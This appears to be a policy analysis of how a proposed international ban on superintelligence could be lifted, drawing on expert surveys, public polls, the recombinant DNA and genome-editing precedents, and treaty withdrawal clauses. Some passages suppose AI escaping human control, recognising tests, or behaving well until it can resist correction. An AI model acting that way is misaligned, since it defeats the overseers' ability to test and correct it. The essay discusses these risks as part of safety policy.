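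However, a proof covers only the written requirement. Programmers can state formally that a program never writes outside its own memory, but nobody knows how to state that it never harms people, since a harmless-looking sentence could persuade someone to start a war. The proposal also starts by extracting algorithms from neural networks, which would require an equally complete understanding of how a model works. Finke reports that many AI developers consider provably safe systems unachievable, and suggests that a treaty could require provable safety only for a class of AI that would deliver a significant part of the economic benefit.

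Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, does not think anyone can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead, as with most other technologies. The members would then have to agree on what level is acceptable.

### A numerical ceiling

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2024 essay in Time. Countries would halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, China and elsewhere judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. A developer could still build a general AI system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the system was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which the essay describes as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors.

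A limit of 0.002% is one in 50,000. By the decision rule that compares a wrong lifting with a year's delay, it suits a disaster about 50,000 times as bad as the delay. That is a strict standard but not an absurd one for human extinction. The trouble is that it applies to each model separately, so the total risk depends on how many models there are. If the risks are independent, they add up as follows:

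| Models, each with a risk of 0.002% a year | Combined risk in one year | Combined risk over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 39% |

Reactor accidents also add up, but humanity survives them. A ceiling for superintelligence would have to cover all systems combined, and the members would need a way to divide it among developers.

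It would also be very hard to show that a system met the limit. A developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to establish from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 0.002%. Nuclear engineers do not have that much experience either, so they calculate the risk from well-understood physics and the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no comparable set of parts with measurable failure rates, and experts cannot tell a 3% risk from a 30% risk, let alone certify that a risk is below 0.002%. Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while admitting that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

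In their longer treatment of the treaty, Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests of AI models cannot yet certify safety, and quote the British institute saying so. They discuss safety cases instead, in which a developer lists the hazards and argues from all the available evidence that the risk is below the regulator's limit. The easiest safety case to make is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and the British institute has published a sketch of such an argument for cyberattacks. This approach cannot work for superintelligence, which by definition is more skilled than people at essentially everything. Its developers would have to show either that it would not use its abilities against people or that people could stop it, and the evidence for such claims is much less mature.

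### How far experts agree now

AI Impacts ran the latest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar loss of power was 10%, twice the figure from a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. If consensus on safety meant that nine in ten experts put the risk below 1%, at least 41% of these researchers would have to cut their estimates more than tenfold to reach it.

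The same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress globally over the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% favoured faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. Many of them evidently accept a substantial risk of catastrophe and still do not want to slow down. They agreed more about research, and 72% wanted more work on AI safety. These answers are two years old and probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

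Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer but much smaller poll that the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

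A treaty's council could adopt the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 participants from 37 countries. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study defined catastrophe broadly, including losses of more than $100 billion, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. When the experts listed their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. A council drawn from this group might agree that AI was dangerous without agreeing on which danger had to pass before the ban could end.

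Some of the people closest to the most advanced systems are more worried. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the Los Angeles Times reports. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. The interviewees are not a representative sample, because the organisers found them through their own contacts and members of safety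 teams were over-represented. But these views suggest that working at a leading laboratory does not reliably reassure people.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists once halted part of their own research and then agreed on how to resume it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, could carry genes from a tumour virus out of the laboratory and into people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and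 no one is known to have broken it.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They could not conclude that the experiments were safe, because hardly any data existed. They agreed instead to match the precautions to the suspected danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded.

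The moratorium therefore ended after seven months with a consensus about precautions. Agreement that most of the work was harmless came later, as evidence accumulated. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed a nutrient missing from the human gut. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory. Few or none became infected, although critics read some results as evidence of a new route of infection. Thousands of other experiments had made nobody ill. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed only ordinary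 precautions.

This is the best precedent for following scientific advice to lift restrictions, but the biologists had an advantage that AI researchers may lack. They could carry out a small version of the feared experiment on mice in a sealed laboratory, and the effects of a mistake would probably have stayed small. AI researchers can similarly test weak models, but the results will be weaker evidence about a system capable enough to recognise a test or escape the laboratory.

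Most of the experts at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments themselves. Laboratory technicians, who would have been infected first, and people who lived near the laboratories had little say. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded in 1976 by halting the riskier experiments at its universities while a panel of residents heard evidence. After months of study, the panel allowed the research in early 1977 with some extra safeguards. The residents had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which made that conclusion easier for others to trust.

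In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the wish to avoid legislation, and later the commercial promise of biotechnology, influenced how scientists presented the evidence. The scientists' verdict has held up well for half a century, but that does not show that a group with so much to gain would have recognised a real danger if there had been one.

### If agreement never comes

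Some critics expect that a condition of scientific consensus would never be met. Every large field has dissenters, and in the debate over superintelligence they include people who have spent their careers warning of extinction and are unlikely to change their minds. If consensus required unanimity, a small group could keep the ban in place forever.

The Statement requires only a "broad" consensus, however, and scientific bodies often reach firm conclusions despite objections. Some prominent biologists, for example, opposed the restrictions agreed at Asilomar. Finke expects opinions on AI to converge as the risks become more apparent, and suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts. Its first results would probably contain many contradictions and no clear majority. Opinions could also converge on the view that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, in which case the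 condition would remain unmet and the ban would stay in place, as intended.

Financial interests are a more serious problem because they affect the experts whom governments would most want to ask. Companies that would profit from lifting a ban employ many of the leading researchers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her for this reason. A long ban would also create research institutes, inspection agencies and jobs whose funding depended on the danger continuing. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave a panel that knew little about the newest systems, so governments would do better to appoint people with opposing interests and give them access to the same evidence. Two teams that want to prove each other wrong are more likely to find a flaw than one team that considers itself neutral.

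The hardest objection is that researchers may be unable to test whether superintelligence is safe without building it. Dean Ball has raised similar doubts about the phrase "until proven safe." Developers could partly address this by making each system only slightly more capable than one researchers already understand. Barnett and Scher would let the range of permitted AI work expand as understanding improved, and they ask under what conditions a secure, closely monitored project could continue during a halt. Small steps help only if danger grows gradually. If a model behaved well until it became capable enough to resist correction, tests on earlier models would be falsely reassuring.

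Supporters of the ban can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to have it, because nobody should switch on a machine if nobody can tell in advance whether it will kill everyone. The reply is sound, but it changes the proposal from a conditional ban to a permanent one, since nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. Governments should know this before they sign.

Stuart Russell reads the Statement more modestly, as a demand for adequate safety measures, and this reading offers an answer to these objections. It is consistent with his earlier written statement to the US Senate, where he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. Makers of medicines and aircraft already work under such rules, and few people would call a drug banned because it has not yet been tested.

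On this reading, consensus is much less of a problem. A regulator would examine one system at a time, using evidence its developer had to supply, and would not need to settle what the whole field believed. A few determined dissenters could not block approval. But the Statement's text is stricter than Russell's description of it. It requires scientific consensus and public support, whereas a drug regulator can approve a medicine while many doctors still have doubts and does not have to ask whether the public wants it.

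## Public support as a condition for lifting

The Statement on Superintelligence would also keep its ban until there is "strong public buy-in", so agreement among scientists would not be enough to lift it. The text leaves open which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, and who would measure public support.

### Reasons to ask the public

Scientists can estimate the chance that superintelligence will cause a disaster, but they have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking. Someone with an incurable illness may accept a higher risk than a parent of young children. Everyone would bear the risk, including people in countries with no AI industry, who might see little of the profit. In Hardin's launch announcement, Yoshua Bengio says the public needs "a much stronger say" in such decisions.

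Some harms would remain even if the technology worked as intended. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner could still take most people's jobs and would give the owner great power over everyone else. Although researchers can certify that a system follows instructions, they cannot certify whose instructions it should follow.

Many people worry about the misuse of AI and its effects on jobs and inequality at least as much as about a loss of control. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, while 5% expect it to create more. *Globally, More People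 Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes similar pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

### The case against a public veto

The public condition changes the outcome only when scientists consider the technology safe and the public still refuses it, because an unsafe technology would stay banned under the scientific condition alone. If superintelligence could cure cancer, a mostly healthy majority could vote to keep the ban while patients died. Future generations, who have no vote, would also lose the benefits.

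Public opinion can also change because people see a technology working. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought test-tube babies were against God's will. In 1978, soon after the first one was born in England, Gallup found 60% in favour. If doctors had needed strong public support before trying the procedure, they might never have produced the healthy child who helped to change people's minds. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, doubts that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met the Statement's two conditions.

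However, in vitro fertilisation mainly affects the families who choose it. People could lose their jobs to superintelligence even if they never used it, which gives them a stronger claim to a say. That claim justifies a ban only while nothing milder would protect them. Income support, taxes and limits on who may own such systems might deal with lost work and concentrated power without depriving patients of a cure. A public vote is therefore easier to defend if people vote on a plan that includes such measures, rather than only on whether they want superintelligence.

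The condition would also give companies a reason to win people over. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. A company could seek support by sharing its gains widely, but it could instead spend more on advertising.

### What the polls asked

The most direct evidence on a ban comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until they can prove it is safe and controllable, or never to build it. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible",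 which the institute presents as support for the status quo.

The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), divide the 64% into 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would accept it once it was shown to be safe. Another 16% favoured development, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Companies already develop AI through normal business processes, so support for the status quo is arguably closer to 16% than to 5%. In Hardin's announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes everyone who is undecided or content with ordinary commercial development.

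Before answering, respondents read that many researchers thought superhuman AI might arrive within months or even weeks of human-level AI, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. This background helps people answer a question they may never have considered, but voters in a real referendum would hear competing campaigns instead. Respondents could also support several policies at once. Regulating AI like software had more support than an immediate pause until safety is proven, so many who backed the pause may have been equally happy with a milder policy.

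Among people who scored high on a test of what current AI can do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the test asked whether AI can already deceive people or resist being shut down, among other questions, so people who follow warnings about AI were likely to do well on it. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development.

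Three polls taken within about two weeks in September 2026 show how much results depend on the answers offered. In a Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), nearly half chose to pause AI development rather than let it continue. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), where people could choose a slowdown, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and a slowdown was again the most popular. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the shares for that poll's two least popular answers, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its sample.

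The 64% figure also appears in an AP-NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In that poll, it is the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast, which people can believe without wanting a ban.

| Poll of US adults | Sample and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000; 29 September–5 October 2025 | Superhuman AI: never 30%, only once shown safe 34% |
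| Politico | 2,064; 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS News | 2,051; 16–18 September 2026 | Most would slow AI down, very few would stop it |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202; 24–27 September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

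Quinnipiac's condition for resuming development is weaker than the institute's because it requires only that developers evaluate a system's safety. Respondents who chose that answer did not say what should happen if developers found the system dangerous.

Polls show the public's general mood about AI much more clearly than its support for any one policy. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys that chose their participants at random, and excludes polls that anyone can sign up for. In all five, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Many in that last group would have picked a side if the poll had offered no middle answer. In the September Quinnipiac poll, which Roser also cites,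 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. None of these questions mentions superintelligence or a ban.

Wording may have affected earlier polls too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that about 60% of Americans supported the six-month AI pause proposed in 2023. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found slightly lower support that year and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

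### Why support for a ban does not predict support for lifting it

The institute's survey gives a rough idea of how public support might change if scientists declared superintelligence safe. If the 34% who were waiting for proof of safety accepted the verdict and joined the 16% already in favour, support would reach 50%. It would reach 70% if everyone who was undecided or had mixed views also decided in favour. The remaining 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, so if a treaty required three quarters of the public to agree before the ban could end, some of them would have to change their minds.

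People might come to support lifting a ban, since those surveyed in 2025 were reacting to companies they distrusted and a technology they had never seen. But a long ban would also change what people regard as normal. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance, and found that more of them chose an investment when the money was already in it. Development is the status quo now, but after twenty years of a ban, the same preference for leaving things alone would favour keeping the ban.

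Fear might fade too, especially if the ban worked. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. A state has reason to pause only if it thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. They read recent polls as a sign that people see the danger as growing, which makes a moratorium more likely. By the same logic, two uneventful decades could make the danger seem smaller and increase support for lifting the ban even if the technology were no safer, leaving the scientific condition as the only protection.

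### Which public

The institute polled only Americans, but when Anthony Aguirre presented the poll, he said the institute had asked "humanity if this is OK" and complained that AI developers never had. Americans are unusually wary of AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about it.

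The research company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Malay Mail's *Malaysians upbeat on AI’s daily benefits* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents on average thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, with 85% in China and 38% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its samples in several countries were more urban, educated or affluent than those countries' populations.

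These answers concern today's products, but they show how much the method of counting matters. Suppose 85% of people in China and 38% in the United States supported lifting a ban. Average support is about 62% if both countries count equally, and about 76% if every person counts equally, because China has about four times as many people. A treaty that required 75% support would therefore lift the ban only if every person counted equally. If the treaty required a majority in each country, the ban would stay, because fewer than half of Americans would support lifting it.

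The world has about 8.2 billion people in 193 member states of the United Nations, and the main ways to establish public support treat them very differently:

| Method | Whose views count | Large and small countries |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | A sample of residents | In a single world sample, India and China would supply about 35% of respondents |
| Legislatures | Voters, through their representatives | Each country takes one decision, whatever its size |
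| Referendums | Citizens who turn out to vote | A single world total favours large countries, while a majority in every country would give each one a veto |
| Citizens' assembly | Perhaps 100 people chosen by lot | With seats shared out by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States 4, and most countries none |
| Ratification by states | Governments, and often their parliaments | With one vote each, the 97 smallest states form a majority with less than 5% of the world's people |

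Polls are cheap enough that supporters of lifting a ban could repeat them until one gives the result they want. Suppose the treaty requires 60% support and true support is 59%. A single poll of 2,000 people has about an 18% chance of showing 60% or more because of sampling error. If supporters commission a poll every month, the chance that at least one reaches 60% within a year is about 91%. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the question, the date and the polling organisation in advance, or require several consecutive polls to reach 60%.

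Legislatures can negotiate over the details, for instance by lifting a ban only alongside a programme for people who lose their jobs. But voters choose their representatives for many reasons, which may not include superintelligence. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither main party on AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that only 24% of registered voters wanted Congress to oversee the technology, slightly fewer than chose the technology industry.

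A referendum tests public support directly, and Ireland used one to lift its ban on abortion. Voters had added the ban to the constitution in 1983, so only another referendum could remove it. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens studied the subject for five months from late 2016 and recommended a far more liberal law. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's members had time to hear and question experts, while voters made the final decision. This process would be harder to use for an international ban, because neither the United States nor China has ever held a national referendum, and a world assembly of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if its members were a perfectly random sample.

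Ratification is the established way for states to accept a change to a treaty, but it lets governments that face no competitive elections ratify without consulting their people. If three quarters of the world's states had to ratify the lifting of a ban, the 49 smallest, with about 0.4% of the world's population, could block it. The European Union limits this problem by requiring a double majority for many decisions, normally 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A worldwide version would protect both large and small countries, but the United States, with only about 4% of the world's people, would be unlikely to accept it.

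When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answer was international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators. Many people may not want to make that decision themselves, and the judgment of scientists they trust may be enough for them to support lifting a ban.

### Heritable genome editing

The closest precedent for the Statement's two conditions comes from heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. By 2015 a new method, CRISPR, had made such editing much easier, and Chinese researchers had tried it on human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible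 to edit embryos intended for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Later reports and summits kept the demand for safety but changed the demand for consensus:

| Year | Source | What it asked of society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First international summit | Broad societal consensus on the proposed use |
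| 2017 | Report of the US National Academies | Continuing public participation |
| 2018 | Second international summit | Attention to societal effects |
| 2019 | Call for a moratorium in *Nature* | Broad societal consensus in the country that wants to proceed |
| 2020 | International commission of science academies | Extensive public dialogue before a country decides |
| 2023 | Third international summit | Further public discussion |

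The change between 2015 and 2017 was large, because organisers can consult the public and then proceed despite its objections, which a requirement for consensus would prevent. The 2017 report accepted that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict supervision, without requiring society to agree first. Meanwhile, the safety condition became more precise. The 2020 commission wanted researchers to show that they could make an intended change reliably without causing unwanted ones, and it would have limited the first uses to serious single-gene diseases in families with few or no alternatives.

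In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Neither of the 2015 conditions had been met, and doctors already had a safe way to prevent the infection. The summit's organisers condemned the work as irresponsible, but their closing statement also said that it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. The 2015 conditions were not law, and one scientist was able to produce gene-edited children without meeting them.

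In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg, who had led the call to halt recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. The group proposed that governments forbid all heritable editing for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, justified the use openly and established that its own society broadly agreed. The proposal restored the consensus condition but made it national. National consensus is far easier to establish than worldwide consensus, and it is a reasonable condition for a treatment that mainly affects one family. It would not suit superintelligence, because a public that agreed to take the risk would impose it on everyone else.

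The Washington summit required societal consensus on each proposed use separately, and public opinion varies a great deal between uses. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. Nobody treated the 72% as the consensus the summit had required. An AI treaty could likewise require public support for a specific project, with a named operator and stated limits, instead of for superintelligence in general.

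Britain has lifted part of a related ban. Its law forbade doctors to implant embryos with altered DNA, but in 2008 Parliament made an exception possible for diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The treatment replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and daughters pass the change on to their own children. The fertility regulator reviewed the science, held public workshops and commissioned a representative survey, which found more support than opposition. Most of the more than 1,800 replies to a later open consultation were hostile, probably because opponents had organised. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128, and in 2025 doctors reported the birth of eight healthy babies. Parliament could defend trusting the survey over the consultation because the survey had sampled the whole population.

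Progress on editing the main genome has been slower. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and that none explicitly permitted it. The third summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop treatments that change only the patient's own cells, so they had a commercial reason to keep their work separate from embryo editing. A fixed-term ban can begin without agreement on how to measure public consensus, but governments would face that question when the ten years ended.

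## Withdrawal by a single state

A rule for lifting a ban constrains only the states that stay in the treaty. Japan could not win three quarters of the votes in the whaling commission, so it left and resumed commercial whaling. In the earlier example of a fifteen-member council, requiring twelve votes kept the chance of mistakenly lifting a ban to about 0.2% over 20 years. Suppose two of the fifteen members could build superintelligence on their own, and each has a 1% chance per year of withdrawing. The chance that at least one of them leaves within 20 years is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. Requiring fifteen votes instead of twelve would not reduce that chance.

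How much a withdrawal matters depends on which state leaves and on the danger the ban addresses. A state that leaves the whaling convention kills some whales, but other states' restraint still protects the rest. A state that leaves a ban on superintelligence and then builds it could defeat the ban's purpose for everyone.

### The extraordinary-events clause

Most arms-control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union put this clause into their 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and later negotiators copied it almost word for word. *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol 2002) discusses how the clause coexists with another standard phrase, that the treaty is "of unlimited duration". This phrase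 means that the treaty has no end date, but it does not oblige any member to stay.

The departing state judges for itself whether events are extraordinary, and no court or council has to agree. But the withdrawal clause imposes a delay and, in most versions, requires a written statement of the events. This gives the other members some time to negotiate and an argument to answer.

| Treaty | Notice | Who must receive it | Other terms |
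|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article X | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council | Statement of the extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | The other party | Statement of the extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XIII | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | Statement of the extraordinary events |
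| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | 90 days | All parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Statement of the extraordinary events |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines, Article 20 | 6 months | All parties, the depositary and the Security Council | Any reason, fully explained; no exit takes effect during an armed conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Article 17 | 12 months | The depositary | Statement of the extraordinary events; no exit takes effect during an armed conflict |

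Secondary accounts of these clauses contain mistakes. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three in the treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The campaign group ICAN says in *about the treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons* that a state cannot withdraw while it is involved in an armed conflict; more precisely, it can give notice but remains a party until the conflict ends. The 90-day notice period for chemical weapons matches the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

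Three months is short by international standards. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. Leaving a treaty on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons could be far more dangerous than leaving a fisheries agreement, yet the weapons treaties are among the quickest to leave. This is probably because governments accept limits on their weapons only if they can withdraw quickly when threatened.

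Governments seldom use the withdrawal clauses they negotiate. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. That is fewer than one withdrawal for every three treaties, even though each treaty has many members. But this average includes postal conventions and tax agreements, so it is a poor guide to a ban that members may come to see as a matter of survival. The details of the few arms-control cases are more informative.

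### North Korea's two notices

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' nuclear sites, had just demanded access to two places where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. North Korea cited that demand and a joint American and South Korean military exercise as its reasons. The treaty's three-month notice period left time for talks with the United States, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

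That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, but on the usual reading of Article X, a new withdrawal required a new three months' notice. Many members have never recognised the withdrawal, and the United States still treats North Korea as a violator of the treaty.

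The legal dispute made little practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has tested five more. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days of the first test. Scher and colleagues cite these sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, but acknowledge that they did not stop the programme.

An AI treaty could at least prevent a state from keeping the option to leave on one day's notice, by providing that a suspended withdrawal notice lapses and that the full notice period starts again. MIRI's draft has no such provision.

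### When a great power leaves

The meaning of the ABM Treaty was in dispute long before the United States left it. Article V forbade both sides to develop, test or deploy space-based missile defences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the two governments also agreed to discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which hoped to put laser weapons in orbit, argued that this passage exempted new technologies from the ban on development and testing. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the argument. Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. A ban on superintelligence worded around today's training methods would invite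 the same dispute once somebody found a new method.

Congress did not have the same control over withdrawal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Finke quotes Bush's public explanation that the treaty hindered defences against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. A law review article, *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002), quotes an earlier speech in which Bush also objected to a thirty-year-old treaty that kept the country from pursuing promising technology. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not seek its approval before withdrawing. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued, a federal court dismissed their case.

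For the United States, a treaty can be much harder to enter than to leave. Ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, but in practice a president acting alone has been able to withdraw. A demanding voting rule for lifting a ban would not prevent this, because a government that wanted superintelligence could withdraw from the treaty instead of seeking the votes.

Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) reports that the Russian parliament's law ratifying START II listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would justify leaving START II. That treaty was directed against land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia abandoned it on 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. Relations did not break down at once, and the two countries had signed a new agreement to cut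 their deployed warheads that May. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came closer to a true ban, prohibiting all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing and fielding a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China was free to build such weapons because it had never joined. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited, so the six-month notice period had not prevented it from preparing. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but withdrew that promise in 2025.

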